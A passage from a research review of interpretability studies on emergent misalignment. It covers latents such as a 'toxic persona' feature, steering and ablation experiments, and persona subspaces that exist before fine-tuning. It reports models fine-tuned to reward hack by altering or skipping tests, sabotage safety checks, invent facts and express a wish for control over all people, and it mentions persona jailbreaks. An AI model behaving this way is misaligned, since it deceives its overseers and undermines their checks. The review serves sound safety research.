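Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, especially prompts to play a character without moral limits. Its peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent and offered it one wish, its response included "unlimited control over the lives of all people". They named the latent "toxic persona" because it seems to represent a character rather than a single trait.

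Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is active on long passages of satirical bad advice, #31 on sarcastic reported speech, and #55 on sarcastic characters in fiction. The other three sarcasm latents concern descriptions of what not to do, understatement, and scathing reviews. The last three of the nine relate to fiction and first-person narrative.

These latents could become stronger during fine-tuning because they help the model predict bad advice. A model that already represents a malicious or sarcastic adviser can lower its training error by relying more on that character, which then affects its answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adding the direction of latent #10 to the original GPT-4o. The prediction error fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice can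 therefore reduce the error by strengthening this latent, although strengthening other latents might reduce it more.

Among the models fine-tuned on good or bad advice and code, the increase in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Even its average activation on a single question could classify the models accurately. Nine of the misaligned models had also been used to select the latent, so the test was not fully independent.

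Latent #10 does not separate out every model that gives answers a judge rates as misaligned. It was not very active in some versions of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written answers and code, much of it harmless. These models gave many incoherent answers and some that the judge rated as misaligned. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

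### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues first compared the directions of the ten latents and found that they were not equivalent, though their cosine similarities were clearly higher than those between random latents, especially among the sarcasm latents. If all ten were versions of one misalignment direction, steering with any of them should produce much the same behaviour.

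They then scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal actions more often but did not increase its factual errors. Latent #31, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. A single component shared by both latents could not easily explain this difference, because steering with either latent would add that component and should increase both kinds of misbehaviour.

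Fine-tuned models also behaved differently depending on their training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Models trained on subtly wrong advice were less likely than those trained on obviously wrong advice to recommend illegal actions or give absurd answers. None of these patterns of behavior matched the effect of steering with any one latent.

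The activations showed a similar pattern. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate #249, the understatement latent. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive combination of latents and the most distinctive behaviour. Steering with #55 also had the strongest effect on absurd answers, which fits its greater activity in models trained on obviously wrong advice. The comparison between datasets used only one model for each, so it is only suggestive.

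The ten latents may not be ten separate mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder can divide one mechanism among several latents, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether one latent still has its effect when the others are removed. However, the differences in behaviour mean that a single direction does not fully describe misalignment, even in one model.

### Latent #10 as an early warning

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data in a set of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of health advice examples were subtly wrong, while code required 75% bad examples. In both cases, latent #10 became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The sarcasm latents were less useful as warnings, and some did not become more active as the share of bad data rose.

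The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The 6,000 training answers to programming tasks passed the tests by altering them, skipping them or hard-coding the expected results. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation. Latent #10 was still more active in it than in a control model trained on honest solutions, but less active than in broadly misaligned models.

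The cheating model did misbehave in other ways. It was more likely than the control to give confident answers that required tools it did not have, remove safety checks that slowed its work, and invent facts about events after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues repeated their search for latents on these three tests. A latent for lying and deceiving was the second most effective at increasing false answers about tools, and one for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at increasing the sabotage of safety checks. Steering with the toxic persona latent (#10) increased the sabotage and the invented facts, but not the false answers about tools. This latent can therefore be a warning sign of misbehaviour that it does not fully control.

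A latent can also stay elevated after the visible misalignment has almost gone. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice for 35 steps, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%. Latent #10 became less active but did not return to its original level. Some misalignment may have remained hidden, as in the models of Dubiński and colleagues, or the latent might also respond to something that does not lead to misaligned answers.

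### Single features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) applied a similar method to four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This comparison removes changes that come only from learning about the field.

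They took the 200 features that had increased most in each field and chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. They then used these features to steer the models trained on good advice. The table shows how many features produced misalignment, and compares the highest misalignment rate from a single feature with the rates from harmful fine-tuning.

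| Model | Features that worked | Best single feature | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 25.4% to 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 20.7% to 26.7% |

The most effective feature, in Gemma 3, is active on requests to adopt an "uncensored" or "evil" persona and closely resembles OpenAI's latent #10. Its misalignment rate of 62% may be somewhat inflated, because Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same eight questions they used to report the result. Choosing the strength this way cannot explain the whole effect, however. They also tested 50 random features from the same top 200 in each of the three smaller models, again at the best strength, and these averaged at most 0.2% misalignment, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the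 deliberately chosen features.

Most features that increase during harmful fine-tuning therefore have almost no effect on misalignment by themselves. Among the chosen features, the size of the increase did not predict the effect of steering. This agrees with the OpenAI results, where latents that increased more than latent #10 affected misalignment less.

Different features in one model can cause different kinds of misbehaviour. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features each led to a different answer to the same question. One led to fantasies of being worshipped, another to strict rules about men's and women's roles, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation.

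#### Reducing misalignment

Vetter and colleagues also steered the misaligned models away from the harmful features. In Gemma 3, subtracting the persona feature cut misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical model and from 27.1% to 6.3% in the security model, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal model. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reduce misalignment consistently across the three fields. In Gemma 2, however, subtracting the feature for fantasies of worship reduced it to about 1% in all three.

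Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. The rate fell from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama's medical model with a feature for the assistant's role, and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2's with a feature for polite uncertainty. As with refusal, several directions can therefore raise or lower the overall rate of misalignment.

These reductions are weaker evidence than ablation would provide that the misaligned models depend on the features. Subtracting a fixed multiple of a feature's direction pushes the activation in the opposite direction even if the feature was inactive, so it could counteract misalignment that comes from elsewhere. The same limitation applies to the negative steering by Wang and colleagues.

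#### Tracing features to documents

Vetter and colleagues studied 23 harmful features and ranked a million web documents by each feature's average activation to see what kind of text activates them. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercion, and political opinion pieces. Features related to sarcasm activated on an ironic or mocking style across many subjects, so some features may represent a way of writing rather than harmful content.

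The documents came from an open collection, because the developers have not published the models' training data. The ranking shows only which documents activate a feature, not whether those documents created it.

Fine-tuning on the raw documents increased the target feature in 21 of 23 cases. When Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the documents for three of the features and paired them with suitable user requests, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini write new requests and answers based on the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these produced 10.4% misalignment with less than 10% incoherence, compared with 4.0% misalignment when the starting documents were random. Misalignment therefore depended on both the content and the form of the examples. The results are also another reason for caution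 about early warnings, since training data can strengthen a harmful feature without producing coherent misalignment.

### Eight behaviours and an effective dimension of 1.63

Steering suggests that misalignment has several components, but the behaviour of fine-tuned models can look almost one-dimensional. Domingues and colleagues measured this with EMERGE, a benchmark published in November 2026. It has 3,202 test items covering abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. With r as the rate of a behaviour, they defined its shift as

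shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

For example, if a model's deception rate rises from 50% to 75%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rose by half as much as it could have.

Fine-tuning the eight models on each of the 13 datasets gave 104 models, each with a profile of up to eight behavioural shifts. Domingues and colleagues found that the profiles had an effective dimension of 1.63, measured by the participation ratio. Eight independent behaviours would give a value close to eight, and randomly shuffled data gave 7.38. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance and increased all eight behaviours. The second, mostly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and the third, mostly CBRN, for 4.1%.

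Yet one component does not determine a model's profile. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The median difference in average shift within a pair was 0.04, but for the behaviour that differed most, the median difference was 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

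#### How both results can hold

The two results measure different kinds of variation. Before computing the effective dimension, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the models trained on it. This removes the average differences between datasets, such as the difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on bad advice in the OpenAI experiments. The comparison of pairs with equal rates keeps those differences.

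The subtraction leaves mainly the differences between models trained on the same data, and some models are far more susceptible than others. The average shift was 0.565 in Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. Because a resistant model shifts little in every behaviour and a susceptible one tends to shift a lot in most of them, the eight behaviours would rise and fall together across models even if each had a separate cause.

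The first component probably largely measures susceptibility. Shuffling the data removes the differences in susceptibility too, so the comparison with 7.38 shows only that the behaviours are not independent. A stricter test would also subtract each model's average shift before counting dimensions.

The variation outside the first component is also substantial. The first component leaves 22.5% of the variance unexplained, so if each behaviour's shift is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the typical remaining standard deviation is √0.225, or about 0.47. Two models with the same overall rate have similar values on the first component, so comparing them makes this remaining variation easier to see.

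The second and third components may partly reflect scoring error, because deception and CBRN dominate them, and the judge models agreed least with human labels on those two behaviours. The OpenAI experiments still give some independent support for treating deception separately. In those experiments, a deception latent increased false answers about tools, but the toxic persona latent did not.

The value of 1.63 describes behaviour, and the number of directions in the activations could be different. For example, ten latents that always became stronger together could produce one dimension of behaviour while occupying ten dimensions of the residual stream.

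### Variance and intervention

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, measured how many dimensions misalignment occupies in a model's activations. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images and text, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. The model then gave harmful answers about unrelated pictures. Counting the worst of three answers to each question, its average misalignment score was 70.7 out of 100, compared with 1.4 for the original model. In the fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned answers, ten components carried 60% to 70% of the variance. Gulati and Raval concluded that the misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

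This conclusion does not follow from the measurement. Activations vary with subject, wording and many other things, and the largest components may be unrelated to misalignment. If the variance were 9 along a direction for the subject of a picture and 1 along a direction for malice, the first component would explain 90% of the variance, but removing it would leave the malice unchanged. Gulati and Raval also report no equivalent figure for the original model, whose activations might be just as concentrated.

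Their results for the vision encoder strengthen this concern. The encoder processes the picture before the rest of the model combines it with the question and writes an answer, so its activations cannot depend on whether that answer is harmful. Fewer than five components still carried most of the variance in those activations, and Gulati and Raval call these a misalignment subspace too. The concentration more likely reflects the pictures or the encoder's normal activity.

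Gulati and Raval also steered the model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. At the best setting, the misalignment score fell from 70.7 to 50.4, so either this direction accounts for only part of the behaviour or the steering was imperfect. Steering at the same strength five layers later lowered the score only to 69.1. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced it more than steering did, to 40.8.

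None of these interventions tested the ten components. Ablating the components would show whether the misalignment depends on them, provided the model could still describe pictures and answer ordinary questions.

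## Whether the misaligned direction exists before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on bad advice could create a misaligned direction or strengthen one the model already has. An existing direction would explain why the change is compact. If many layers already respond to a vector for something like "reckless author", training can change the model's answers on every subject just by increasing the component along that vector. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is active on pretraining text about morally questionable characters, which suggests that such vectors exist.

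This idea is part of the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* summarises it, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters.

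Nadaf contrasts this with a simpler account, in which training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of these happen to affect other behaviour. The two accounts make different predictions. If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers should be able to find that character before fine-tuning, and blocking it during training should prevent broad misalignment.

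### A subspace found before any bad training

Nadaf looked for the character in Qwen2.5 14B, the chat model that Soligo and colleagues used in 2025 to make their bad-advice models. The model first answered each question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious, helpful writer. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations could not come from the answer's content. Persona vectors lack this safeguard because they are computed from answers with different wording.

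There were four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. In each, Nadaf computed the average difference for 12 questions at 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors, and kept the four directions that best captured them. These four directions span the domain's persona subspace. The overlap between two such subspaces is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the θs are the angles between the best-matched directions in the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide. For random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, which corresponds to angles of about 45 degrees. All six pairs of domains were between 0.479 and 0.545, so code shares the structure too.

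However, random subspaces are a weak baseline. Nadaf repeated the extraction with prompts that varied the writing style, such as formal and casual, and with prompts that varied the topic. The style subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.801 and the topic subspaces by 0.455, so an overlap of 0.513 is not unusual for contrasting system prompts.

More usefully, Nadaf checked whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace, by combining the four domains into a shared core of eight directions for each type of contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so most of it lies outside both. The overlap with style is still over 100 times the random value, which makes sense if reckless authors also write somewhat differently.

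The persona core captured 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. This is less impressive given that eight directions fitted to four completely unrelated four-dimensional subspaces would capture 50% on average.

### Removing and adding the subspace

For the causal tests, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the experimenter removed this subspace from the activations at every token:

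x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. This formula extends the one for ablation to several directions. The experimenter switched off the removal before testing the model. The table compares this intervention with others on the same subspace.

| Intervention | Misalignment without it | Misalignment with it | Same intervention on a random subspace |
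|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove from activations of the finished model | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Remove from weight updates during training | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not tested |
| Keep only this part of the weight updates | 26.7% | 11.5% | Not tested |

Removal during training eliminated misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions. It also cut the misalignment rate on extreme-sports advice from 25.9% to zero. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the removal. The subspace overlaps the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.565, but the rate was still zero when Nadaf first took out the part of the subspace that lies along the axis. This suggests that the removal did not work by disturbing the assistant persona.

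Rao and colleagues argued that features of the training data, such as answer length, could explain some findings about emergent misalignment. Such features cannot explain why models with the real subspace removed differed from models with random subspaces removed, because both trained on the same data.

The random subspace is still a weak control. Four random directions carry about 0.08% of the squared length of a typical activation, and the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might disrupt training similarly. Nadaf used only one random subspace and did not run a control matched for share of squared length.

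The more serious problem is that the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave bad financial advice on 90.2% of the relevant test questions, while the model trained without the subspace never did. A method that prevents the model from learning its training data will also prevent that data from causing broad misalignment. Perhaps giving reckless financial advice is itself part of the reckless character, as Nadaf suggests. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was missing, and reverted to its old behaviour once the subspace was restored. Testing the model with the subspace still removed would help distinguish these explanations.

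#### Adding the direction to the untouched model

Nadaf also added the subspace's leading direction at the same three layers of the original model, without any fine-tuning. Adding a vector 0.15 times the typical length of an activation produced 0.3% misalignment, and the rate rose to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment in this range. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent, so misalignment rates at that strength are hard to interpret.

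Adding one direction per layer is therefore enough to make this model broadly misaligned, and these directions exist before any harmful fine-tuning. But they came from prompts about a writer who gives harmful guidance, so adding them resembles telling the model to act as that writer. The result shows that the model can play this character, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes it do so.

The test on the fine-tuned model is more direct evidence of what fine-tuning does. Removing the subspace from that model reduced misalignment by only about 36%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. Soligo and colleagues instead extracted a direction after fine-tuning, and removing it at just one layer cut misalignment from 17% to 4%. The models and questions differed, but the gap suggests that much of the final misalignment lies outside the subspace that Nadaf found before fine-tuning.

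### Compact in activations, spread out in weights

Removing the subspace from the activations during training prevented misalignment, but blocking the trained matrices from writing along the same subspace had no effect.

Both results are possible because a layer can produce a direction that training never wrote to. Suppose r is the direction for a reckless author, and the original model has a later layer that writes along r whenever its input has a large component along another direction, u. Training can then increase the component along u, and the later layer will write along r without any change to its own weights. Removing r from the activations prevents this, but blocking updates along r does not. Similarly, Soligo and colleagues found that the vector written by their rank-one adapter was almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction in the activations.

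Many different weight changes could increase the same few components, so a compact direction in the activations does not imply a compact change in the weights.

Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training or without any training, and none selectively removed the disposition:

- Removing a direction for the misaligned disposition from the original model's weights reduced its ability to write villains on request more than it reduced its preference for misaligned answers.
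- Subtracting the persona component from three published bad-advice adapters did not selectively reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of each adapter's weight change.
- Removing the subspace from six matrices of the original model did not make it harder to induce misalignment by adding the direction to the activations. A fresh extraction found about 97% of the new subspace inside the one that the edit was meant to clear.

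These edits are weaker evidence than the activation tests. Nadaf measured their effects by comparing the probabilities of prepared aligned and misaligned answers, and did not check what the edited models would write. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way. The last edit could also easily fail its test, because it changed matrices that write the direction, while the test added the direction straight to the activations, bypassing those matrices. The fresh extraction is more informative because it shows that other parts of the model could still produce the subspace.

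Nadaf found eight output directions shared by the three published adapters, and fine-tuning's weight updates were about 100 times more concentrated there than chance would predict. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing along these directions lowered its preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The change was small, and statistically borderline when Nadaf grouped related questions. The intervention also reduced the model's ability to depict a bad character. Nobody has tried removing these eight directions from a finished model.

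### The first step of training

If the model already has a representation of a bad author, training might start to use it immediately. Nadaf tested this with the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment and the same code framed as educational. For each of 195 pairs of prepared answers to a question, the preference for misalignment is

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

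Nadaf calculated how fast M would change along the first training update. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, M would rise faster for insecure code than for the same code framed as educational. The difference must therefore come from the framing, which fits the idea that training responds to the apparent intent behind the code.

The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. Training on ordinary helpful chat would also initially raise M faster than training on insecure code. After 375 training steps, the predicted difference did not appear in the free-form answers either. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models 4.5% to 8.0%. The proposed mechanism therefore has only a weak effect here, and that effect cannot explain broad misalignment by itself.

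Nadaf also tested whether a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it covers more subjects, since a character who gives bad advice on everything is easier to infer than one who is only bad at finance. Training on data from four domains raised the probability of misaligned answers more than simply merging four single-domain models did, but the comparison reversed when the measure also included the probability of aligned answers. A judge model rated 26.9% of the four-domain model's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for single-domain models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

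### Evidence from base models and pretraining

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through instruction and safety training, so the results cannot show when the structure first appeared. The safety training could have created a representation of harmful authors by teaching the model to avoid them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors very early in OLMo's pretraining, which is some evidence that pretraining creates this representation. An early model does not follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the story. This method requires a model that writes fairly fluently, so the vectors may form before it can detect them.

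Traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while a vector for humour was barely usable by the end of pretraining. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the vectors through later training, steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective mainly after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Later training seems to suppress the traits without removing their directions. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on bad data, so their results show that the vectors are available but not whether emergent misalignment uses them.

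Drake and Eberstadt connect the two more directly, using Qwen2.5 32B. They extracted a misalignment direction from models fine-tuned on insecure code and found that a classifier could detect it in the base model, with an AUC of about 0.89. A base model that understands text should represent harmful and harmless answers differently, so detecting the direction is a weak test. When they added the direction to the base model, it gave misaligned answers to 6.3% of a new set of questions, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added. The effect is small, but it shows that the base model can express the direction in its answers as well as represent it.

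They also built a persona vector from the ordinary chat model, using contrasting instructions and no misaligned fine-tune. Adding this vector to the chat model raised misalignment to 11.5%. Adding the direction from the insecure-code models, scaled to the same length, produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to 0.55, so instructions elicit a somewhat different character from the one fine-tuning produces.

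In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, about 21% of answers were misaligned. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced this to about 10%, but after ablating the persona vector built before fine-tuning, the rate was 27.3%. An existing vector can therefore produce misalignment in one model without being necessary for misalignment in another. Together with the 36% reduction that Nadaf found, this suggests that fine-tuning does more than strengthen a direction that researchers can find in advance.

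#### One character or several

If fine-tuning on every kind of bad data selected the same character, the resulting directions should point the same way. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice. They used whitened activations, which are rescaled so that directions in which activations ordinarily vary a lot do not dominate the comparison.

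After whitening, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Noisy estimates do not explain the low values, because directions from repeated training runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. Whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the datasets' directions share a small component but are mostly different.

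Whitening also reduces the weight of directions along which activations vary a lot, so it could hide a direction that strongly affects behaviour. The ablation results still support Drake and Eberstadt, since removing the code direction did not reduce misalignment in the medical model. Li and colleagues found the same for insecure code and medical advice in Olmo. The persona selection model can allow for several related characters, but it then gives less reason to expect a single misalignment direction.

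#### Honesty in a fine-tuned Llama model

Another direction that exists before fine-tuning still affects the model's behavior afterward. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model. Two steering methods reduced the misalignment rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, and both raised scores on an honesty test above the original model's.

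The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their result shows that the old direction still works, but a direction extracted from the fine-tuned model might work better or point elsewhere. More than half of the misalignment also remained, so it cannot consist only of a loss of honesty along this vector.

### Steering away from misalignment can increase it

Pushing a model away from an existing misalignment direction during training, which is meant to prevent misalignment, can increase it. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the misalignment direction from its activations. Averaged over three runs, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. Misalignment in the 32B model rose less, from 19.2% to 28.4%.

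This probably happens because training compensates for the steering. Suppose the bad advice is easiest to predict when the component along the direction is 2. If the experimenter subtracts 3 throughout training, the weights have to supply 5 to reach 2, and they still supply 5 when the steering stops. Adding a persona vector during training to prevent a trait uses the same effect in reverse.

Removing the component altogether gives training no incentive to produce more of it, because the projection deletes whatever the weights produce and the training error does not fall. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while training the 32B model on insecure code with a low-rank adapter. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model kept most of the narrow skill, since 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random removal.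 This experiment shows prevention more clearly than the financial-advice experiment, but the direction came from a model that was already misaligned.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the contrast differently. In their view, the direction is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so removing it forces the model to learn another solution. For medical advice, they see the direction as part of a solution spread over many dimensions, and training rebuilds it. The experiments differed in data, training method and suppression method, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Removal succeeded on financial and sports advice, and those datasets are as openly harmful as the medical one, which suggests that the suppression method matters.

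### Collapse of the model's characters

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, whether or not it also selects a more harmful character. In its main experiment, models played 100 different people and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. The answers also became less repeatable in all four model families, with stability falling by an average of 75% after insecure-code training and 60% after secure-code training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore causes much of this damage too.

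A general loss of ability does not explain the extreme answers. Scores on a broad knowledge test showed no clear decline, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple number-lookup task with the same answer format.

The moral ratings are harder to reconcile with a simple switch to an evil character. When researchers had the original models play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, without any role-play, gave high ratings to nearly everything.

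The evidence from activations is weaker. In the last layer of Qwen3 235B, the effective dimension of the activations for 1,000 role-play prompts fell by 10.5% after insecure-code training, about seven percentage points more than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra reduction was only half a percentage point. The reduction rules out a uniform shift of all the characters as the whole explanation. But there was only one training run for each dataset, and a difference this small could vary between runs.

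A low effective dimension could mean that the model's distinctions between characters have collapsed, rather than that one well-defined character controls its behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that both can occur together. An experiment that preserved the model's role-play answers during bad training would show whether misalignment can occur without the collapse.

### Whether broad misalignment is easier to learn

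Soligo and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2026, in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. As Drake and Eberstadt summarise it, general misalignment achieves lower training error and is more stable than giving bad advice in only one field. Training therefore tends to produce general misalignment even though the data don't require it.

This does not require the model to have a ready-made character, but such a character could explain why the general solution is easy. Drake and Eberstadt measured how the training error changes as activations move along the misalignment direction. At the start of training on insecure code, moving towards misalignment reduced the error, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit is unrelated to bad intent.

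They repeated the measurement on fully fine-tuned models, where the size of the slope matched the order of the misalignment rates:

| Training data | Size of slope | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Broad misalignment seems to appear when the direction remains useful for predicting the training data. This pattern is promising but needs more tests, because it comes from only four datasets, each used for one run per starting model.

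The timing of misalignment gives mixed support to the claim that the broad solution is easier. In the financial-advice experiment, 30.0% of answers were already misaligned a quarter of the way through training, slightly more than at the end. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mastered the training task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Drake and Eberstadt also found that full fine-tuning on insecure code taught the narrow skill and that misalignment never exceeded 0.75%.

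The general solution may therefore be easier for advice but not for code. This fits Li and colleagues' distance-based account, since bad advice is closer to the general test questions than code is.

A direction could also be easy to learn because moving along it barely affects the model's existing predictions. Nadaf tested this on the eight output directions shared by the published adapters. If a weight change of size ε alters the predictions by an amount proportional to ε^β, an exponent β above 2 would indicate an unusually flat direction. The measured exponent was 2.001, the same as for random directions within error. The predictions were about seven times as sensitive to changes along the shared directions as to changes along random ones, which might help training find this solution quickly because small weight changes have large effects. But Nadaf chose the shared directions because they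 appeared in successful fine-tunes, and adapters trained on harmless data might show the same sensitivity.

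## How the training method affects how compact a trait is

Most of the misaligned models described so far learned from a few thousand examples with the same kind of fault, often through a small adapter. Either choice could make a trait compact. If one change helps the model predict every example, training can make that change with a single fixed vector, and a small adapter may have little capacity for anything more complicated. Faults that arise in ordinary training, which uses varied data and can change all the weights, might occupy many more directions.

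### Traces of the training topic

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six were trained on the bad-advice datasets. Another six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

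The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the opening tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

δ = mean(fine-tuned activation − original activation)

δ reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Between 20% and 80% of the 20 words that δ made most likely were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the type of organism. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added δ while this model wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke turned into a pitch for high-growth stocks.

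To test how informative these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, while the best agent without the traces managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since an agent could meet it for a bad-advice model by naming the subject or noticing that the advice was bad. When specific details were required, the figures fell to 30% and 1%.

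#### Why training produces a constant shift

Suppose every training document is about baking. Adding one fixed vector to the activations can make baking words more likely everywhere, which lowers the training error on all the documents. The model doesn't have to learn when baking is relevant, because the training data contain no case where it isn't.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the shift. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the original model's component:

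x′ = P x_original + (I − P) x_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / |δ|²

If δ points along the first axis, the original activation is (1, 0, 2), and the fine-tuned one is (4, 1, 2), then the result is (1, 1, 2). This restores the component along δ to its original value, whereas ablation would set it to zero.

The replacement raised the prediction error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift helps the model predict its training data. On ordinary web text, the replacement lowered the error in two of the three models, which suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting. In the third, a Gemma model, the error rose slightly, but control vectors had a similar effect. Each control vector was the difference between the original model's activations at two random token positions. This is a stricter comparison than a random vector because the model uses such directions. The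 experiment covered only models trained on false facts, so it does not show that misalignment comes from a constant shift.

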